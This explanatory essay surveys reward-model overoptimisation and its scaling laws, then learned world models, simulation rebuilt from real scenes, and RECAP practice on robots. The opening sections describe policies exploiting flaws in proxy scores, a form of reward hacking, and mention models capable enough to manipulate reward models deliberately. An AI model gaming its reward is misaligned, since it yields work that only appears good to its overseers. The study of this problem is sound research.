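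Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the true reward under best-of-N sampling follows a simple curve. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting policy is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the flaws in the stand-in score erode the gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Take the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

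| Samples, N | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first 16 samples bring 90% of the maximum gain that this stand-in score can provide. After the peak at about 148 samples, quality falls slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Training the network further moves the policy much faster. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The true reward in reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

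Asking people to judge every point on such curves would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead and defined its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The stand-ins were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on most of those labels. The team then optimised against each stand-in and tracked the gold score.

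The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at up to 60,000. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the results. Larger stand-ins had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. Stand-ins of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

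Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. As in the earlier search over 100 moves, independent, normally distributed noise of the same size for every answer makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one, but doesn't turn it into a loss.

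Because the experiment defines true quality as the gold model's score, it can't show what happens when people prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

### Later tests of the curve

The same rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve from reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used as a stand-in for true quality.

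Yang and colleagues found the pattern with rubrics. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weaker machine judge for the reward and a stronger one to check progress every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The stronger judge is also a flawed language model, but a constant bias in it could not have made its score fall while the weaker judge's rose.

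Their remedy is to hide a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Hiding about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it.

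A flawed score does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a score that overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. The damage comes from errors concentrated in the answers that selection favours.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes for methods like best-of-N: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their theorem that quality changes direction at most once, whatever its relation to the stand-in score, is too broad. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the stand-in score and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then picks a good answer 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and almost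 always with 10,000, so quality changes direction twice as N grows. The four shapes do cover cases in which quality changes direction at most once as the stand-in score increases. Khalaf and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing the best N, but it requires some answers whose true quality is known.

A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have followed the worst of the four shapes. After training on a stand-in score, it got 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier errors. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.33 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often logs an average per word, so the figure for a whole answer may be larger. Even so, staying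 close to the starting policy did not prevent the drop. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL divergence.

If the stand-in is the weak point, more human judgements should help, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

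$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Each part of the formula is a separate limit. A policy that stays within $K$ of its starting point can't select very strongly, whatever it has learned. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't support a better choice than the best of those answers. That best answer improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the second limit by only about 41%. Moving the policy further than the comparisons justify brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation.

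In the experiments, the best gold score under best-of-N sampling fitted this formula closely. For the smallest stand-in, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Aouad and colleagues selected among existing answers and did not train a policy, and their labels came from a model. Still, slow growth would explain why people's judgements are such an inefficient replacement for the rules of Go, which determine the result of every finished game without extra labelling.

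New judgements help more when they cover the policy's current answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote new answers, a gold model compared them, and a new reward model was trained on the comparisons. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and pooling the data from all the rounds worked best. For most versions, the gains tailed off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score, so going from one round to three adds almost four times as much as going from three to four.

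### When the world responds to the new policy

Fresh judgements describe the world as it was when they were collected, but deploying a new policy can change it. When a self-driving car changes lanes, nearby drivers react. Regular readers may tire of an opening that worked the first ten times.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study this by measuring each proposed update in two ways. A cheap verifier estimates the improvement without the world's full response. The real improvement compares each policy in the world that it brings about:

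$$\Delta_* = J(\pi';\,\mathcal{M}[\pi']) - J(\pi;\,\mathcal{M}[\pi])$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $\mathcal{M}[\pi]$ is the environment that results from using $\pi$. An update is a reversal if the verifier predicts an improvement but $\Delta_*$ is negative.

In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, the researchers let the opponents adapt to each new policy for either one step or eight. Among the updates that the verifier rated as good, 2.5% were reversals after one step of adaptation and 51.7% after eight. The researchers also examined 90 test cases from Leduc, the even simpler Kuhn poker, and Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent simulations. In 51 of them, none of the verifier's top-ranked options was among the best once the environment had responded.

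AlphaGo Zero's opponent also changed during training, but the program could immediately play new games against it, so its training data stayed current. A household robot would have to wait for the household to change its habits before it could collect data on the new ones.

Improving the verifier's average accuracy doesn't necessarily fix it. Wang and colleagues prove this with a list of policies of evenly spaced quality, which the verifier scores perfectly except that it swaps the scores of one neighbouring pair. With 100 policies whose quality runs from 0 to 1, its average error is 0.0002. Yet if the improvement process keeps proposing to replace the better policy in that pair with the worse one, every update it accepts lowers quality.

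The practical remedy is to test some updates in the responsive world before choosing one. These tests take substantial resources, so Wang and colleagues developed PIVOT-KG to choose which updates to test. It learns from past cases how far off the verifier tends to be, then tests the update whose result is most likely to improve the final choice. In HighwayEnv, a driving simulator, it could test four of eight proposed updates. The update it chose fell short of the best available one by 0.0055 on average, compared with 0.0435 when the four tests were picked at random.

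That result came from a redesigned experiment, after two earlier HighwayEnv studies were inconclusive at their main settings. In the first of those studies, PIVOT-KG did worse than random selection when allowed only one test per decision. In other environments, PIVOT-KG clearly helped in Leduc but made almost no difference in Kuhn, and the main comparisons in Melting Pot and a second driving simulator were inconclusive.

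All of these experiments ran in simulation, and the method relies on it. Each test started the old and new policies from the same state and exposed them to the same random events, so that chance affected both alike. This comparison can't be done on a real road because the same traffic can't be repeated for the second policy.

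## Can a learned or reconstructed model replace the simulator?

A program can replay a model of traffic as many times as needed, whereas real traffic can't be replayed for a second policy. One way to get such a model is to train a network to predict what follows from an action, which gives a world model. The other is to rebuild a real scene inside a conventional physics simulator, which computes motion from equations that people wrote. World models have had their clearest successes in games.

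### MuZero: planning without the rules

MuZero runs AlphaZero's loop but searches with a learned model instead of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

- The representation function, $s^0 = h(o)$, turns the observation $o$, such as a board position or recent screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
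- The dynamics function, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, $(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$, takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

At each step down the search tree, the program uses $g$ where AlphaZero used the rules. For training, it takes a position from a game it has played and runs the next five moves of that game through $g$. At each move, it compares the model's predictions with the move probabilities the search produced, the rewards that followed and, in board games, the final result. It then uses the errors to adjust all three functions together.

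The hidden state only has to lead to the right rewards, values and move probabilities, because the search uses nothing else. It does not have to resemble the board. A model that also had to predict the next screen would use much of its capacity on details that do not affect any decision.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. To test the learned model directly, the team took a Go network trained with searches of about a tenth of a second per move and let it search for up to ten seconds. It played as well as a version that searched using the real rules, so the model's errors did not build up enough to weaken its play. In Atari, longer searches helped less and stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

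MuZero's model replaced the rules only inside the search. The practice games still ran on the real rules, which determined the legal moves and the winner. If the model overrated a move, the program would play it, do badly and train on the result. The program played about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years at normal speed, and a kitchen robot can't collect corrections on that scale.

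### Dreamer 4: practice inside a recording

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Getting a diamond when starting with no items takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent must choose from the screen image alone. Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of human play, recorded with the players' actions, and did not play the actual game during training.

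It learned in three stages. A network first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for events such as obtaining a new item. In the last stage, the policy practised inside the model, starting from recorded situations, choosing its own actions, and receiving generated frames and predicted rewards. Training made the more successful actions more likely and penalised the policy for straying too far from the players' behaviour.

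In the real game, the resulting policy made an iron pickaxe, the tool for mining diamonds, in 29% of attempts and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first program to get diamonds after learning only from recorded data. The rate is low, but the task is very long and the policy had practised it only in a learned model's predictions.

A model trained on a fixed set of recordings has to extrapolate when it predicts the results of actions the players never tried, and no new games are played that could correct those predictions. Minecraft recordings show exactly when a player obtains an item, so rewards are easier to label than in robotics.

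### Imagined practice for real robots

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, apply the same idea to physical robots. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One round of imagined practice runs as follows:

1. The system picks a camera image from a real recorded attempt.
2. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements.
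3. A video model generates what the cameras would show during those movements.
4. A value model rates each generated image by how close the task seems to completion.
5. The policy trains on the proposed movements together with a label for how good they were.

The label is the advantage, computed over the $H$ generated images:

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the current image rates 0.40 and the next four generated images rate 0.42, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. Their average is 0.48, so the advantage is +0.08. If the robot instead drops the brick in the generated video and the ratings are 0.41, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.25, the advantage is −0.07. The policy learns which movements go with which label and is then asked to produce movements with the best label.

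RISE doesn't have to generate a whole task because the value model rates partial progress. Since errors in generated video accumulate, RISE keeps its lookahead short and ends it with a value estimate, continuing from a generated image at most once before returning to a real one.

The value model needs real failures as well as successes. It first learns to estimate how much of a demonstration has passed, but Yang and colleagues found that this estimate can miss subtle mistakes, so they also train it on real attempts that end in a reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure.

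RISE first trains its video model on two large collections of robot recordings, then adapts it to each task. The policy's starting data for a task include human demonstrations, successful and failed robot attempts, and human corrections. With this preparation, RISE beat earlier methods by more than 35 percentage points at sorting bricks from a moving conveyor, 45 at packing a backpack and 35 at closing a box.

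*WMPO* (2025) also optimises a vision-language-action model entirely inside a learned model. Like RISE, it predicts full images, whereas MuZero predicts only the rewards, values and moves that its search needs. One reason is that the robot policies build on networks already trained on real images, so they need images during practice too. Another is that a model can learn to predict video without any scores. MuZero did not need that training signal because it had millions of scored games to learn from.

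### How a policy exploits the model

A policy trained inside a model, like a search that uses one, favours actions the model overrates. If a hasty grasp succeeds more often than a careful one in the model, the policy will learn the hasty grasp, even if the careful one works better on the real robot.

Video models are prone to this mistake. Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XPACE*, warn that a model trained only on successful demonstrations tends to predict success even when the actions are wrong. They add failed attempts and recoveries to the video model's training data, but do not train the policy to imitate the actions in these examples.

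XPACE also limits what the policy can exploit. The robot, a humanoid made by the carmaker XPENG, learns partly from demonstrations by people who operate it remotely, and these rarely show how to recover from a mistake. XPACE uses the video model to create the missing examples. A program picks a moment in a successful demonstration and plans a small detour: one hand drifts off course for 8 or 16 frames, then returns over the same number of frames. The model generates what the camera would see during the detour, and the real recording supplies everything before and after it.

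Automatic checks compare images from each detour with the real image where it began and discard detours that do not return closely enough. The policy trains on each sequence from the detour's farthest point onwards, so every example begins with an error and ends with a real success. The policy does not control what the model generates, so it cannot learn to exploit the model's errors. However, the robot learns only to return to what the human operators did, not to find a better way of doing the task.

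The team tested the policy before and after this training on three real tasks, with 20 trials per task each time.

| Task | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a basket | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Pour water from a bottle | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Hand a cola to a person | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 37 of 60 (61.7%) | 52 of 60 (86.7%) |

Pouring accounts for nine of the 15 extra successes. The improved policy also had more training than the original, and the experiment did not include a policy with the same extra training but no recovery examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training alone.

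The generated recoveries made up only 8% of the final training mixture, but the model that produced them used 5,000 hours of human and robot video. By comparison, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (September 2026).

*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which trains a robot on corrections to its own failures. DGAC takes a state in a failed attempt from which the robot could still have recovered and samples several corrective movements. A learned model predicts the result of each, and the movement with the highest predicted value becomes a training example. Because this is best-of-N sampling inside a model, the chosen movement may be the one whose value the model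 overestimates most. DGAC reduces this risk by using the robot's successful attempts to guide which corrections it considers.

DGAC's model predicts visual features and the 3D paths of points, which is less than full video but more than MuZero's hidden state. It first learns from videos of people, but *Learning from Failure* (2026), a retitled version of the paper, points out that these videos contain few of the failures that robots run into. DGAC therefore updates the model with the robot's own successful and failed attempts before using it to make corrections.

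Across seven real tasks on a wheeled robot and a fixed arm, average success rose from 40% to 81%. On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also compared several methods:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 41.3% |
| RECAP, which learns from real practice | 61.3% |
| RISE | 76.0% |
| DGAC | 85.3% |

These averages are all multiples of 1/75, which suggests 15 trials per task. If so, DGAC succeeded 64 times and RISE 57 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DGAC's lead over RECAP, 64 to 46, is harder to attribute to chance. But the team ran RECAP and RISE without the human corrections that both normally use, so the comparison may understate how well they work with that help.

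### Rebuilding the scene in a physics simulator

A conventional physics simulator applies the same equations at every step, so it doesn't drift into implausible images after a few seconds. Its errors come mainly from wrong inputs, such as an incorrect shape, weight or friction, and from simplifications in the equations.

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), argues that this is how robots will learn to be reliable. He bases his argument on a comparison with language models, which first learned to imitate text from the web, then to imitate better-chosen examples, and finally to solve problems by reinforcement learning. Vedder says this last stage now uses most of their training computation and has largely stopped the confident guessing that imitation had encouraged.

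Vedder thinks robot models are still at the imitation stages and unreliable. People can't keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task until it works well enough, so robots also need reinforcement learning. He is very confident that the solution will be what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which a developer rebuilds a real scene in a conventional simulator, lets the policy practise there and then puts the policy back on the robot.

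A physics simulator is most like the software a language model practises in in that both can be copied and reset exactly, which makes attempts easy to repeat. The comparison is weaker on accuracy, because a simulated gear only approximates a real gear, whereas the code a language model writes in training is real code.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Worlds2Real*, tested whether practice in a rebuilt scene can match practice on the real robot. For each of five tasks, they trained a policy to imitate 60 real demonstrations. They then improved it by training a second network to make small corrections to its movements. One version of this network practised on the real robot and another in a rebuilt copy of the scene, with the same amount of data. Each policy had 30 real trials per task.

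| Task | Imitation only | Plus real practice | Plus practice in the rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 66.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Stack cups | 53.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Insert a gear | 43.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Pull out a tissue and wipe a table | 46.7% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Tighten a bottle cap | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Average | 52.7% | 84.7% | 91.3% |

Practice in the rebuilt scenes led to ten more successes than real practice over 150 trials. That difference could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the two did about equally well. This is still a strong result for simulation, because nobody has to reset the objects between simulated attempts. Gu and colleagues suggest that simulation may have an advantage, since the policy trained on a wider range of object positions in the same amount of data.

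The quality of the copy made a large difference. SimFoundry, an earlier reconstruction method, produced gears without teeth and spaced their shafts incorrectly. After practising in that scene, the policy inserted the real gear in 40.0% of trials, compared with 43.3% before any practice.

To build the better copies, Gu and colleagues used an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent writes scripts that model the objects, compares the rendered scene with photographs or video, tests interactions and revises whatever looks or behaves wrongly. If it has a recording of objects moving, it also adjusts properties such as friction until the simulated motion matches. In seven tests that each used a single video, its estimates of friction, bounciness and pendulum length were off by 4.2% on average, compared with 119% for the simulator's default values.

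General scenes are much harder to copy. On recordings of rooms and objects from three public collections, the system scored 0.108 out of 1 for reproducing visible surfaces to within a centimetre, and the next best method scored 0.037. The test was strict, with no correction for errors in scale, but it suggests that the accuracy achieved for a peg or a gear does not yet extend to a whole kitchen.

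### Practice without an exact copy

A practice scene may not need to copy a particular room. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks that were related to real recordings but not copies of them. For example, they turned a recording of someone organising sunglasses into the task of closing a sunglasses case.

In their system, RPG, a language model controls the robot by calling short programs, such as one for picking up an object. Practice improves these programs and the instructions for using them, but does not change the weights of any network. In each round, the system attempts 22 simulated tasks. A second copy attempts the same tasks, but the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. If only the second copy succeeds, the problem is probably in how the first one perceived the scene or chose its actions. If both fail, the programs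 may be at fault.

RPG keeps a revision only if average success rises and no task loses more than one success in five attempts. On starting positions that it had not practised, success rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the fifteenth. Five rounds of practice brought success to 78.2% when RPG used the copy with exact positions, but only 50.9% when it did not. A simulator with imperfect physics can therefore still help, because its state is fully accessible.

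Only part of the gain was in physical skill. One round changed only the instructions, telling the language model to act on its current estimates instead of repeatedly looking again, and success rose from 43.2% to 73.6%. Most of the later improvement coincided with revised and added programs.

After calibration, the finished system succeeded in all 30 trials on a real robot, ten for each of three tasks. A comparison system using GPT-6 Astra Pro succeeded in 14. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, so the result doesn't establish near-perfect reliability. RPG folded the towel in three of ten simulated trials and all ten real ones, but the real test had looser criteria for a good fold.

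### Does simulation break down on harder tasks?

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) doubts that this approach will extend to most useful work. His argument centres on the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the world. The gap is small for walking because floors are easy to simulate. As one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk and transferred the policy to a real one without changes.

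Hammering a nail is harder to simulate than walking, because the result depends on the forces and friction between hand and hammer. Lee argues that most valuable robot tasks are more like hammering, and that nobody can simulate a rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine accurately enough to train a robot.

His hammering example is weaker than the argument it supports. It comes from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand learned an awkward grip by trial and error, while a policy that also used human demonstrations learned a better one. Both hands were simulated, so the example shows the value of demonstrations but is little evidence about transfer to real robots. The gear and bottle-cap tasks in *Real2Worlds2Real* also depend on contact and friction, and practice in simulation worked well for both.

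Results on soft objects fit Lee's argument better. Seven of RPG's 11 failures in its final simulated test were in towel folding. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, the tissue task had the lowest success rate after practice in the rebuilt scene, but also after real practice, so it may be hard wherever the robot practises.

Lee's earlier essay in Understanding AI, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, raised two deeper problems. One is that simulating people requires predicting their decisions, which physics equations can't do. By 2021, the self-driving company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, yet its cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. The essay also cited Waymo's absence from freeways, but the company has since begun carrying passengers on them, so the limits of combining simulation with real driving were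 not fixed.

The other problem is that a simulator can miss failures nobody has thought of. An engineer who simulates a rocket has to decide which details to leave out, and choosing well requires knowing how rockets fail. If nobody knows that fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, the simulator may leave it out, and no simulated launch will show the problem. Lee concludes that building a good simulator often requires real data, and that a simulator cannot replace that data.

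Lee also claims that simulation gets exponentially harder as tasks grow more complex, but he offers no measurements. More complex tasks don't always need a more accurate simulator. *Reticulating Splines*, a control-theory blog post on argmin, says that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and describes a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more detailed one. A policy that checks the result of its movements several times a second can correct many small errors before they add up.

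Developers can also vary the simulator so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of mistakes. Gu and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 demonstrations spread over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds, and policies trained on more worlds did better in 100 new simulated scenes. If the slipperiness of plates varies between worlds, for example, the policy has to learn a grip that works across the range instead of relying on one value. But this helps only if the real plate falls within that range, and developers can't vary a property that they don't know matters.

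### What comes back, and what is still missing

| What the rules of Go supply | Learned world model | Rebuilt physics scene |
|---|---|---|
| Exact next state | An estimate, most reliable for a few steps from a real situation | An estimate that stays consistent over whole tasks but can be wrong about shapes, friction and people |
| Restart | From any recorded situation | From any state of the rebuilt scene |
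| Final score | Usually another learned estimate | A program can check exact positions, once someone has defined success |
| Repetition | No wear or breakage, but generating video takes a lot of computation | No wear or breakage, and many copies can run at once |

A learned model can almost completely replace a simulator for restarting and repeating attempts, although generating video is slow. RISE chose a fast video model that generates 25 steps in under two seconds over a more detailed one that took more than ten minutes. A learned model is only a partial substitute for predicting the next state, and researchers still need real attempts to find out where it is wrong.

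The biggest problem is still how to score the results. A simulator gives the exact positions of a towel's corners, but someone still has to decide how close together they must be for the towel to count as folded. In RPG, people checked every success test before practice began. Scoring is the main problem for a program that writes essays, so a model of this kind helps it even less.

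## Can a robot improve by practising on real hardware?

A robot that practises on real towels doesn't need a cloth simulator, but it has to work in real time and can't rewind an attempt. A training method for real hardware therefore has to learn from hundreds of complete attempts instead of millions, and many of those attempts will be bad.

RECAP is a method for improving a robot through practice on real hardware (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026, *π*0.6*). The robotics company Physical Intelligence used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes with a pair of robot arms.

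### Learning from good and bad attempts

A robot trained only to imitate people makes small mistakes, such as placing its gripper slightly off target. Physical Intelligence explains in its announcement of *π*0.6* (2025) that each mistake leads to a situation a little different from those in the training data, where a bigger mistake is more likely. The errors build up until the task fails. Training the robot to copy its own attempts would only teach it to repeat those mistakes.

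RECAP combines three kinds of data:

- Demonstrations come from people who control the robot remotely. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of them, covering many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of the task it is about to practise.
- Autonomous attempts come from the robot working alone. A person labels each one as a success or a failure.
- Corrections come from an operator who watches some of the attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake. They show the model how to recover from the situations it actually gets into.

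After each round of practice, RECAP retrains the value function and the policy on all the data collected for the task so far. It restarts from the original pre-trained versions each time, because the team found that this stopped the two models from drifting over several rounds.

### How RECAP labels each movement

RECAP uses a value function to work out which movements in an attempt helped. Each step gives a reward of −1, a failure adds a large penalty, and a success adds nothing. The value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps remaining if the robot is going to succeed, and very low if it is likely to fail. A network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction, using the outcomes of recorded attempts.

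RECAP then estimates the advantage of a movement by comparing the network's predictions before and after it:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its movement and $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$. *π*0.6*, an earlier and longer version of the paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), gives $N$ as 50 steps during practice.

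Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take 1,000 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 900 more, so the robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000, or +50. If the robot instead crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

A drop in the predicted value can reveal a mistake well before the failure it causes. In Physical Intelligence's example, the robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and later can't insert it. If earlier attempts with that grip went badly, the predicted value should fall as soon as the robot grips the portafilter.

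RECAP never has two attempts from exactly the same state, as AlphaGo Zero's search does, so it compares each attempt with what usually happened in similar situations. This works only if the value network can recognise a bad grip from the images.

### Why asking for better movements works

RECAP marks a movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and as negative otherwise. It marks all human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. During training, the policy receives this label as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns to reproduce the movement that went with it. When the robot works alone, the policy always receives the positive label. This technique is called advantage conditioning.

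In the three-move Go example, only moves B and C have positive advantages, so only they get the positive label if the threshold is zero. The old policy played B three times as often as C, so B makes up 75% of the positive examples and C 25%. Imitating those examples raises the expected win rate from 0.475 to 0.5875. A threshold of 0.1 would leave only C and raise the win rate to 0.70, but then only a tenth of the data would be labelled positive.

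For the general case, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, $\ell$ the instruction, and $I$ the positive label. Amin and colleagues write the improved policy as

$$\hat\pi(a|o,\ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction measures how much more common a movement is among the positive examples than in the data as a whole. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy favours such movements. When $\beta$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|I,o,\ell)$, which the network learns to produce when its text input indicates a positive advantage. Larger values can make the robot move too aggressively, so the team mainly adjusts the threshold instead.

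By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy should be at least as good as the old mixture. Advantages average zero under the policy that produced the data, so the average of those above any threshold can't be negative.

The guarantee requires correct advantages, a network that reproduces the labelled movements exactly, and some positive examples in every situation. It also assumes that the robot's observations fully describe the state, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is not true in general. Marking every correction as positive further assumes that operators always make good corrections. None of these conditions holds exactly on a real robot, so RECAP has to be judged by its results.

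The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it chose about 10%, because training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy and only the fastest movements were worth copying.

Policy gradient methods are more common, but they require the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate here because the model produces a movement by gradually refining random noise. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with an approximate policy gradient method and with a method that gives better movements more weight during imitation, using the same robot data for all three. On the T-shirts and shorts task, RECAP completed far more folds per hour than either of the others.

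### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the policy after practice with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. For the collar test, it gives only the final success rate.

| Task and time limit | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
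| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Build, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second |
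| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, 200 seconds | About 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections | 97% success |

Varied laundry was the only task where final success stayed below the 90% range. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

Physical Intelligence claimed in its announcement that practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput for making espresso. The success rate claim doesn't fit the paper's figures. If practice halved the failure rate to at most 10%, the robot must already have succeeded about 80% of the time, so its success rate could not have more than doubled.

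According to the paper, the finished policy also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, but the company's announcement describes an 18-hour run, from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm. In other demonstrations, the robot assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory and folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. Long runs show that the robot can keep working, but only the controlled tests measure how much practice helped.

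The T-shirts and shorts result is the best evidence that the robot can improve from its own attempts, because nobody corrected it during those 600 attempts. Amin and colleagues describe the collar test as learning without any human corrections, but the appendix to the longer version lists 658 attempts with corrections.

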